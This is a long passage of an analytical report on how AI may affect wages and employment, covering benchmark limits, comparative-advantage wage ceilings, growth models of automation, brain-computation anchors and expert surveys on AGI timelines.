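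The estimates also depend on the simulated worker's guesses, as nobody timed real workers. Wan and colleagues compared the estimates with records of how people use Claude and found little or no use on 79% of the tasks for which they predicted a substantial saving. They think people have not yet taken advantage of what AI can do, as often happens with new technologies. But some of the predicted savings may not exist, and the usage records can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

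Wan and colleagues considered only chatbots, so they probably underestimate what AI agents could do in 2026. Physical work was the biggest obstacle they found, and privacy rules and companies' own software systems were among the next biggest. An agent connected to a company's booking system could take a reservation, update the waiting list and text the customer. But privacy rules would still apply to a better model, and a company might have to change its contracts or install its own hardware before letting AI see its clients' files.

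### Work with clients and physical work

The tests leave out much of the work that people do with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that involve communication between people, private information or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Scale AI excluded projects that need direct contact with a client, such as tutoring and customer service. It also excluded work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

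AI may be quite good at some client work, such as customer service. Much of it takes place by text or telephone, and companies have recordings of millions of calls to train on, which is why Kokotajlo counted call-centre work among the tasks with plenty of data. Other client work is harder to test because the client's wishes change during the work. A freelance designer may show a client three rough sketches, learn that the client dislikes all of them, and only then find out what the client wants. An AI agent that gets one brief and one attempt never has this conversation, so its results might understate its ability if it would have asked good questions, or overstate it if it would have handled the client badly.

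The larger omission is physical work, which GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Agents' Last Exam all leave out. In simulations by Wan and colleagues, the most common reason a chatbot would save little time was physical interaction. Even the occupations in GDPval can involve some physical work, since up to 40% of an occupation's tasks could be non-digital.

AI can therefore score high on the remaining tasks and still match professionals on only a modest share of all paid work. Suppose 40% of wages pay for computer work that one person can do alone, 25% for work with clients and colleagues, and 35% for physical work. If AI matched professionals on half of the computer work and nothing else, it would match them on 20% of paid work, measured by wages. Matching them on all of the computer work would raise that share to 40%.

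None of these tests involves a robot, so their scores give no evidence about roofers, dishwashers or home health aides, all on Nilsson's list of jobs. A comparable test for robots would have to take place somewhere the robot had never been. A robot arm in a factory can repeat one movement for years because engineers have arranged everything around it, but a home health aide works in a different house every few hours, where nobody has arranged the furniture for a machine. Because a video of one successful attempt doesn't show how long the robot took or how often a person had to help, researchers would also have to record both.

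The human help a robot needs can cost more than the robot itself. Suppose a dishwashing robot costs $60,000 and works 4,000 hours a year for five years, which comes to $3 an hour. It works at a third of a person's speed, and twice an hour it gets stuck and needs five minutes of help from an employee who earns $30 an hour. That help adds $5 to each hour the robot works, for a total of $8. The robot takes three hours to do what a person does in one, so its work costs $24, while a dishwasher earns $18 for the same work. Halving the robot's price would cut the cost to $19.50, which is still more than the dishwasher's pay. Halving the number of times it gets stuck would instead cut the cost to $16.50.

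Robots also weaken premise 3, that people can copy a trained model without training it again. A company that trained a good dishwashing model could copy the software to a thousand restaurants in an afternoon, but it would also have to build, deliver and maintain a thousand robots. Each additional copy doing office work adds mostly computing costs, but each one doing physical work also needs its own motors, batteries and hands.

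## Limited computing power, comparative advantage and the tasks that remain

Even if AI becomes better than people at almost every task, employers may still pay people to do some tasks. Computing power used for one task can't be used for another at the same time. While there is too little computing power for all the work customers want, it can make sense to give some of that work to less capable people. How much those people can earn then depends on the cost of using AI instead.

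### Comparative advantage and the wage ceiling

Suppose a clinic prepares two documents for each patient, an analysis of test results and a care plan. In an hour, an AI system can produce either 10 analyses or 2 care plans, while a person can produce either 1 analysis or 1 care plan.

AI is better than a person at both writing care plans and producing analyses. But in the half hour AI takes to write a care plan, it could produce five analyses, while a person who writes one gives up only one analysis. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in care plans.

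Say the clinic has 100 hours of AI time and 100 hours of staff time, and needs 100 care plans. If AI writes the plans in 50 hours, it can produce 500 analyses in the other 50, and the staff can add 100, for a total of 600. If the staff write the plans instead, AI can spend all its time on analyses and produce 1,000.

The staff's pay has a ceiling, though. If an hour of AI time costs $100, a care plan from AI costs $50, so the clinic has no reason to pay a person more than $50 for the hour she needs to write one. If an hour of AI time costs $2, she can't earn more than $1. In general, her hourly wage can't exceed

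r × (h ÷ a),

where r is the rent of an AI hour, and h and a are the person's and the AI's hourly output at the task where that ratio is highest. Here it is 1/2 for care plans and 1/10 for analyses.

Efficiency per task therefore matters again wherever compute is limited. If developers doubled AI's speed at writing care plans, the ceiling would fall to a quarter of the rent. The inefficiency in premise 2 protects wages because a person can charge more for a task that takes AI a lot of computing time.

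The rent depends on what the owner could earn by using the AI for other work. If an analysis sells for $10, the owner can make $100 an hour from analyses and won't accept less for care plans. If AI hours become so plentiful that an analysis sells for 20 cents, the rent falls to $2 an hour. The ceiling falls as fast as AI's price for the same work. A $50 ceiling would drop to 40 cents after three years if prices fell fivefold a year, the slower end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found. It would drop to about $11 if prices fell by 40% a year, as Zhu estimated.

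A wage of $1 is less alarming if AI makes everything the worker buys. At either rent, an hour's pay at the wage ceiling buys one care plan or five analyses, whereas an hour of work before AI produced only one care plan or one analysis. But if a room costs $30 a night because land is scarce, the worker must work 36 minutes to pay for it at $50 an hour, and 30 hours at $1 an hour.

### Noah Smith's case for well-paid work

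The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argued that most people could keep good jobs even if AI became better at everything. In his example, a certain amount of compute can provide a doctor's appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's is worth $200. The same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less value, so the human doctor sees the patient. He thinks pay for the work left to humans might even keep rising, because people in a very rich society would readily spend $300 on a haircut.

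Technologists often reply that compute will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that abundant AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more of AI's most valuable work, so the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else keeps rising. This seems too confident, because more computers push the rent on compute down even as demand pushes it up, and comparative advantage gives no reason to expect the effect of demand to be larger.

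The doctor in his example is also more vulnerable than the clinic's staff. A patient who needs one appointment can't make up for a worse doctor by seeing her five times. If the compute for an AI appointment costs $900, the patient gains $100 by choosing AI, so the human doctor can charge at most $100 for an appointment worth $200. If it costs $800, the patient gains $200 from AI, and the human doctor can't compete even if she works for nothing.

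Smith accepts that comparative advantage did not save horses. They were still relatively good at pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but they needed urban land and human care that owners could use more profitably elsewhere. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer, and that no economic law guarantees enough jobs for everyone or pay above a given level. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* similarly argues that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages. A direct reply to Smith, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, objects that the concept depends on simplifying assumptions that fail in unfamiliar conditions.

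When Smith republished his essay two years later, he stressed that he had claimed only that good jobs were *possible*, if something limits AI but not people. Compute is such a limit because people don't need it, but they do need energy, and AI's owners could bid up its price until others can't afford food or fuel. He mentions the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and nearby households have sometimes run short. He therefore favours some legal limit on how much energy and land data centres can take.

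### Chips and power

Smith expects chip production to be harder to expand than energy production. He cites Rock's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, which would make a factory 32 times as expensive after 20 years. Energy prices have not risen much over time, so he infers that something other than energy makes chips hard to produce.

But an expensive factory can still make cheap computing. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, report that the price of a calculation halves roughly every two years. At that rate, a calculation becomes about a thousand times cheaper over 20 years, even as factories become 32 times more expensive. Rock's Law is better evidence that supply responds slowly to demand. Few companies can afford such a factory, so if demand for AI jumps, the hourly price of renting AI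 could stay high until companies build more factories.

Measurements by Zeinali and colleagues suggest that electricity is a small part of the cost of using AI for office work. GLM 5.2 used 0.74 MJ, or about 0.2 kilowatt-hours, per successful task. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 2 cents of a total cost of $3.31. Even if electricity became ten times as expensive, the task would cost less than 20 cents more.

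The total power needed also looks manageable for work of this kind. Each success replaced 3.2 hours of an expert's time, so GLM 5.2 used about 0.23 MJ per hour replaced. If 100 million office workers each work 1,800 hours a year, replacing all of that work at this rate would take an average of 1.3 gigawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Cooling would add to this, as would harder work, on which agents run for much longer. At a hundred times the energy per hour replaced, the total would be about 130 gigawatts, around a quarter of what US power stations generate on average. Power could then limit AI because grid connections and power stations take years to build, even if electricity remained a small part of the price.

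### Restrepo's model of wages and labour's share

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo asks what happens in the long run if AI can do every kind of work given enough compute, and compute keeps growing without limit. His model includes physical work, for which he counts energy as well as compute.

Restrepo separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. If the amount of bottleneck work stays fixed, either the economy stops growing or the price of that work rises without limit. He suggests producing energy, feeding people and advancing science as examples of bottleneck work. The amount of supplementary work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, without the work becoming ever more expensive.

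He finds that AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. This is consistent with comparative advantage because, as Restrepo points out, the theory never required both sides to specialise. Suppose every patient at the clinic needs one analysis and one care plan, and the clinic's AI time grows while its staff time stays at 100 hours. If only the staff write care plans, the clinic can never treat more than 100 patients, however many analyses it has. It can treat more patients if AI writes care plans as well, even though the staff have the comparative advantage in writing them.

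The table shows how many patients the clinic can serve if it divides its AI time in the best way.

| AI hours | Patients, with staff | Patients, without staff | Staff's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 250 | 167 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 1,750 | 1,667 | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 16,750 | 16,667 | 0.5% |

The staff add 83 patients in every row. Without any AI, they could serve only 50, so their work is worth more than it was before AI. But its value stops growing, and its share of the total shrinks towards zero.

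Restrepo's result has the same form. If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + C),

where Q is the economy's compute, C is the compute it would take to replace all human work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Workers' share of income is C ÷ (Q + C). As Q grows, that share approaches zero while wages settle at the value of the compute that people save.

Restrepo argues that total wages would stay at least as high as before AGI, even as labour's share of income collapsed. If a small, representative group of workers moved into a zone without AI, they would produce what they used to. In a competitive economy that already uses its resources efficiently, the move couldn't raise total output. The group must therefore have been producing at least as much outside the zone, and competitive firms would have paid them accordingly.

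This argument covers only workers' total wages, so a translator could lose most of her income while others gain. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if people in the AI-free zone would have to compete with AI's owners for land or energy, which is close to Smith's worry. But the model doesn't support Smith's hope that pay for ordinary work would keep rising with national income.

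The transition to that future could be gradual or abrupt, depending on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. If AI can do a task but compute is scarce, firms automate the task only when it becomes a worthwhile use of compute, and wages change gradually. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, wages can drop suddenly when a better algorithm arrives. The risk is greatest when AI becomes able to do the last task that a group of workers can do, because they have no other work to move to.

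Restrepo's figures suggest the limit could be far away. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second, based on a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of the world's computers. Computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007. At that rate it would take about 44 years to grow 80,000-fold, and if it doubled every year it would take about 16. But AI may need far less computation than a brain for the same job, in which case labour's share could fall much sooner.

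### Why the last few tasks matter

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 90 of those hours' work instantaneous. The workers can spend all their time on the other 10 hours' work, so they finish ten projects in the time one used to take. In general, if a share s of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest is unchanged, output rises by a factor of at most

1 ÷ (1 − s).

| Share of work that becomes instantaneous | Largest possible rise in output |
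|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times |
| 100% | No limit from this source |

Halving the share of work that people must still do doubles the limit this work places on output, so going from 98% to 99% automation doubles the limit, just as automating the first half does. This makes "almost all" very different from "all". An AI that does 99% of the work meets most people's idea of "almost all", but the work left to people still limits output to a hundred times its old level. Once AI does everything, compute and materials set the limit instead.

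Actual gains would usually be smaller. If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster rather than instantly, output rises only about fivefold, because a 100-hour project takes 10 + 9 = 19 hours. The formula also holds only if displaced workers can do the remaining tasks. If only ten of a firm's hundred employees have the skill for them, and they were already busy, output may not rise at all.

However, the formula assumes that every unit of output needs the same amount of the remaining work. Customers may instead buy more of whatever AI makes cheaply. If the last 1% of work is cutting hair, the economy can grow far more than a hundredfold without any more haircuts. Because cutting hair is supplementary work, automating almost all work would then be nearly as good for growth as automating all of it.

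### Jones and Tonetti on weak links

Economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume that every task is essential, so that tasks people do slowly hold back the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one can replace another, is well below one. For example, with two tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, output is

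Y = 1 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂).

If Y₁ and Y₂, the amounts of the two tasks, are both 1, output is 0.5. Raising only Y₁ to 10 increases output to 0.91, and even an infinite Y₁ would increase it only to 1.

Jones and Tonetti use this framework to explain past US growth. Machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slow improvers to fast ones. They estimate that 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. These results depend on their use of ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms automated each year, which they call a "heroic measurement".

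They then simulate the future in two ways. If AI continues the historical pattern of the private economy, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is a sign that the model has broken down, not a forecast. The date is so late because income explodes only when AI takes over the last weak links. Jones (2026) gives an example of a weak link in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

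Jones and Tonetti label their paper preliminary, and its figures are unsettled. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes figures from an earlier version in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but expects automation to come sooner and raise growth to at least 30%. At 13% an economy doubles in under six years, and at 30% in under three. The disagreement is mostly about when AI will be able to do the hardest tasks, which historical data can't settle.

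### Kording and Marinescu on intelligence saturation

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which includes manual work, surgery and classroom teaching. They assume that AI can replace people fairly easily in the intelligence sector and that machines replace them much less easily in the physical sector. They also assume that each sector needs the other's output, so advances in the intelligence sector alone help physical work only to a limited extent, as a better recipe does for a cook.

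They use an elasticity of substitution of 0.6 between the two sectors. Nobody has measured this directly, so they borrow the figure for capital and labour in US manufacturing. They give the physical sector a weight of 0.2 in total output. With those values and physical output held fixed, more intelligence has the following effect.

| Intelligence output | Total output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 |
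| 100 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 |
| Infinite | 11.2 |

Kording and Marinescu call this levelling-off "intelligence saturation". They chose the weight of 0.2 for illustration, so the limit of about 11 is not a prediction. They also try a weight of 0.35, which lowers the limit to under 5.

In the main simulation, wages rise at first as AI takes over intelligence tasks, and later fall. Early on, cheap intelligence makes everyone more productive. Later, so many people have moved into physical work that each extra worker adds little. Under the model's main assumptions, a small amount of automation lowers wages if it raises the share of people in physical work by a larger percentage than it raises output. For example, wages would fall if output rose by 10% while that share went from 30% to 36%, a 20% increase. Economists could watch that share for early warning of falling wages. Doubling physical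 capital, such as machines and buildings, makes wages peak higher.

In simulations where the amount of AI doubles every six months and AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years, wages rise quickly and then level off. If the amount of AI doubles every two years and its output can easily replace physical goods and services, wages fall during automation but then grow without limit.

The evidence for saturation is weaker than the mathematical argument for it. Kording and Marinescu note that the highest earners score slightly lower on cognitive tests than those just below them, but this is weak evidence about a million copies of an AI system. They also cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that found small time savings from chatbots, but those studies predate AI agents that could do much work unaided. The physical sector protects workers only while robots are poor substitutes for them.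 Kording and Marinescu expect this to last because robot prices fall slowly. An industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and still costs about $20,000. A robot that could do many jobs would weaken the case for their expectation even if its price never fell.

### Helping an AI that has gaps

People may also earn money by helping AI when it gets stuck. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) models an AI that is better than people at one kind of knowledge and worse at another. In this model, AI systems work on problems and consult a person about those they can't solve.

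Suppose an AI gets stuck on 100 problems and a person could help with 40 of them. If the AI improves where it is already strong, it might solve 50 of the 60 she couldn't help with. She can then help with 40 of the remaining 50, so her time is more valuable. If the AI improves where it is weak, it might instead solve 30 of the 40 she could have helped with, and she can then help with only 10 of the remaining 70.

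Ide and Talamàs find that improvements in AI's weak areas always reduce labour income if people and AI can combine partial solutions. If one of them has to solve the whole problem alone, such improvements can raise labour income, because the AI also stops passing people some problems they couldn't solve. In that case, a broadly capable AI may be better for workers than an uneven one. Nobody has yet established which kind of teamwork is more common.

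### Tasks for which buyers want a person

Some customers care who does the work as well as how good it is. People still watch human chess championships, even though computers play better. A handmade table can sell for more than an identical one from a factory, and a dying patient may want company from someone who can feel sympathy. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* lists entertainment, professional sport and companionship among the jobs that may remain for humans.

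The wage ceiling doesn't apply in the same way to work that only a person can provide, because no amount of compute can turn a chess match played by an AI into one played by a human. Restrepo, however, assumes that enough compute could make up for any lack of human touch. He asks whether somebody with anxiety would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best therapists, knew her perfectly and was always available. Many people might not. But if customers kept spending 5% of their income on work that only a person can provide, labour's share of income could not fall below 5%, and pay for that work would grow with the economy.

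The money people spend on work they prefer humans to do might not reach many workers. Millions can watch the same chess final, so a few players could earn most of what audiences spend, whereas a carer can sit with only one patient at a time. The preference for humans can also change, especially among people who grow up with AI tutors and companions.

People may also believe that a human should make certain decisions, such as sentencing a criminal or withdrawing life support, even if AI would decide better. Laws that require this would keep some people employed, but could also create a bottleneck. If a doctor has to approve every care plan that AI writes, renting more AI hours won't give her time to approve more.

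## Forecasts based on the brain and on expert surveys

How soon wages change in these ways depends on when AI becomes better than people at almost every task. Some forecasters try to predict this by estimating how much computation the human brain does and when AI developers will be able to afford that much. Others ask experts when they expect AI to reach that point.

### How much computation a brain does

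In the late 1990s, Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10^14 instructions a second to match the human brain. He started with the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement. Roboticists had written programs that did much the same, and from these he estimated that the retina's work takes about a billion instructions a second. He then multiplied by 100,000, because the whole brain is about that many times as large as the retina. This assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computation for its size as the retina does.

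Carlsmith (2020) wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know when AI would be able to do various human tasks. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. One method counts signals between neurons. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections that pass signals from one neuron to the next. Each passes an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second for the whole brain.

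Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to do tasks as well as a brain does, and unlikely that it would take more than 10^21. These are estimates of the hardware needed to run the right software, which nobody has written. An H100, one of the processors in the *Joules-to-GDP* experiment, can do at most about 10^15 low-precision operations a second. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100 running the right software could match a brain.

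Restrepo's lower figure for the brain is 10^16. If the figure were a tenth of that, 10^15, computing capacity that doubled every year would match the world's eight billion brains in 13 years rather than 16.

### Computation over a human lifetime

Forecasters also use the brain to estimate how much computation it takes to *train* an AI system. A billion seconds is almost 32 years, about the age of an adult with an education and some work experience. A brain that does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds does

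10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP.

Developers passed this figure a few years ago. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the formula 6ND gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Google's PaLM, from 2022, has 540 billion parameters, and Google trained it on 780 billion tokens, which gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in 2025. Training Grok 4 therefore took about 500 human lifetimes' worth of computation.

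That comparison depends heavily on the estimate for the brain.

| Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP in a lifetime | Lifetimes used to train Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 1/2,000 |

Training Grok 4 took more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime, by every estimate in the range based on counting signals. Developers would still have far to go only if matching the brain takes 10^21 FLOP per second, a figure Carlsmith thought unlikely to be too low. If they increased training compute fivefold each year, they would close that gap within about five years of Grok 4.

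People and AI systems also reach the figure of 10^24 in different ways. Developers reached a lifetime's computation by training networks much smaller than a brain on thousands of times as many words as a person encounters. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that the largest neural network was about a thousandth the size of a human brain. By the same measure, Nemotron-3-Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, is still about a three-hundredth. Kokotajlo deliberately left open what "size" and "training time" should mean, and accepted that the milestone might be further off than it seemed. Someone who thinks the network must be as large as a brain could therefore argue that nobody has reached the milestone yet.

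### Whether the milestone was misleading

AI does not yet do almost all paid work, although developers passed 10^24 FLOP, about one human lifetime's worth of brain computation, about four years ago. Perhaps the brain was a poor yardstick. One might have expected an AI system trained with 500 lifetimes' worth of computation to exceed the 15.8% automation rate on the Remote Labor Index. The shortfall should be more disappointing because better training methods have increased what each FLOP achieves since 2020.

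Or perhaps the milestone was about right and AI needs a few more years. The optimist in Kokotajlo's imaginary debate allowed a few years after the milestone to work out the details, and powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle. If AI outperforms people at almost all paid work by 2032, a forecast based on the milestone will have been off by about ten years, which would be a good result for a forecast of this kind.

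But the Wright Flyer carried one man a few hundred feet, which is a much smaller achievement than doing most of the world's carrying. The first 747 did not fly until 66 years later. If the equivalent of the Wright Flyer is a machine that can hold a conversation about nearly anything, then ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, arrived almost exactly on time. Outperforming humans at almost all paid work is closer to the 747, and nobody could have predicted how long the 747 would take from the date when engines matched bird muscle.

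### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She treated a human lifetime as only one of several possible guides, which she called biological anchors.

Cotra's lowest anchor is the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, which leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before it learned anything. Her highest anchor is the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past, which she put at about 10^41 FLOP, or 10^17 times the lifetime figure. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only about 5% and the evolution anchor about 10%.

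Most of the weight went to estimates between these two, which combine the size of the brain with what researchers know about how neural networks learn. These estimates depend on how long the system has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but someone who manages a company may wait years. Suppose a brain-sized model does 10^15 FLOP for each second of experience and needs 10^12 rounds of feedback. If each round lasts a second, training takes 10^27 FLOP, about twice as much as Grok 4 used. If each round lasts an hour, training takes 3.6 × 10^30 FLOP, about 7,000 times as much as Grok 4.

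Cotra combined these estimates with forecasts of hardware prices, improvements in algorithms and developers' spending. She estimated an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050, and in 2022 she moved that date to about 2040.

Recent systems seem to need less of the slow kind of feedback than the higher estimates assume. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and no developer could have given them a trillion rounds of feedback on tasks that long. Skills that a model learns from text and shorter tasks evidently carry over to some longer tasks, but it is much less clear whether they carry over to running a company for a year.

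Kokotajlo says the underlying disagreement is about how much "special sauce" AI needs. The optimist he describes thinks size and training are nearly enough, while the sceptic expects developers to need brilliant new insights or an enormous search like evolution's. If the sceptic is right, the amount of computation in a brain is a poor basis for forecasting when AI could outperform humans.

### Yudkowsky's objection

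Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but it would be silly to predict that human-level AI will arrive as soon as a computer can draw 20 watts. He thought computation was no better a guide, because brains and computers use it so differently. If anything, he expected human-level AI sooner than Cotra did.

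The computation needed varies so much from task to task that no single estimate for the brain can show how much AI needs for all paid work. A phone program can beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with far less than 10^15 FLOP per second, while robots with much more computing power struggle with kitchen tasks, an example of Moravec's paradox.

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's framework was more useful for setting rough bounds than for picking a year. On this view, it would be unwise to assume that AI is a century away, even if the lifetime anchor is wrong, because the amount of computation that developers can afford is moving through the range of plausible requirements.

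Computation is also more plausibly relevant to AI progress than electrical power is. Neural networks reliably improve when developers train larger ones for longer, whereas supplying a computer with more power does not improve its programs. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strong against using 10^24 FLOP to predict when human-level AI will arrive, but weaker against the idea that more computation brings it closer. Even the upper bound is uncertain, because 10^41 FLOP would produce human-level AI only if developers knew how to use it.

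Yudkowsky also remarked that Cotra's date was thirty years away, which is where forecasters have habitually put human-level AI. An older survey fits this pattern, though more recent ones do not. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked experts in 2012 and 2013 when AI would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance around 2040 to 2050, about thirty years after the survey, and a 90% chance by 2075.

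### AI researchers' forecasts

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report on the third, from October 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They told respondents that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, to think of "feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that nothing seriously disrupts scientific work.

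A separate group forecast the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year in which the average forecast reaches a 50% probability.

| Answers from | Respondents in survey | HLMI | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
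| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures for that survey come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which gives the 2022 survey's forecast as 2059 rather than 2060. Over eight years, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18.

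Grace and colleagues calculated these years from three pairs of years and probabilities given by each respondent. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. People often describe the results as medians, but the median of the respondents' own even-odds dates can be different. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the method gives 2047, but the median date would be later because two of the three would put their even-odds date after 2047.

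The answers also depend on how researchers ask. In 2023, they asked half the respondents how likely HLMI was by certain fixed years, and the other half in what year it would reach certain fixed probabilities. The first group's forecast gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. That difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. The move was probably still real, because the researchers used both methods in both surveys, and even the later of the two 2023 dates was earlier than the combined forecast from 2022.

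Why respondents changed their minds is less clear. Between 2022 and 2023, their dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and the dates for 11 of them moved later. These shifts are too small on their own to explain why respondents brought HLMI forward by 13 years. They may have changed their minds about the hardest tasks, or about AI in general after the launch of ChatGPT.

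For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. Portfolio reports that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. These researchers may know more about unreleased systems and may also be more optimistic about their own work. The answers were 21 months old at publication. Respondents gave them before GDPval or the Remote Labor Index came out, and well before GPT-6 Astra. The 2042 date is therefore good evidence of what researchers thought at the end of 2024, but weaker evidence of what they think now.

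### The gap between tasks and occupations

In the latest survey, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task 56 years before they could do every occupation. This is odd because an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too, or nearly so.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That requirement should not explain the gap, because the instructions for both questions told respondents to leave adoption out, though some may have considered it anyway.

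Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they point to other differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all occupations.

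If that is the explanation, the later date mostly reflects when the last few occupations would be automated. It would then be a poor guide to when AI could outperform people at *almost* all paid work, which could happen decades earlier. The date for HLMI has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because a single hard-to-automate task would delay it.

Grace and colleagues obtained a third, indirect estimate by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered while they had worked in it. If a field covered half the distance in ten years, the other half would take ten more at the same rate. The median projection from these answers was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for the automation of every occupation. This supports the earlier HLMI date, although each researcher was judging only their own field, such as image recognition.

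AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends dealing with the inconsistency by combining answers to the two main questions. Suppose the average chance by 2047 is 50% on the question about tasks and 20% on the one about occupations. With equal weights, the combined chance is 35%, and it reaches 50% at a date between those for the separate questions. Combining the answers makes sense if they are two imperfect measurements of one belief, but it produces a date that neither group of respondents gave.

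### Other panels and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with good forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the institute's survey of April and May 2026, which counted AI as AGI only if it was better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median expert's date was 2050, and the median for the "superforecasters", those with the best records, was 2047.

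A median date that assumes AGI will arrive this century is earlier than the date by which AGI has an overall 50% chance of arriving. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The overall chance would reach 50% some years later.

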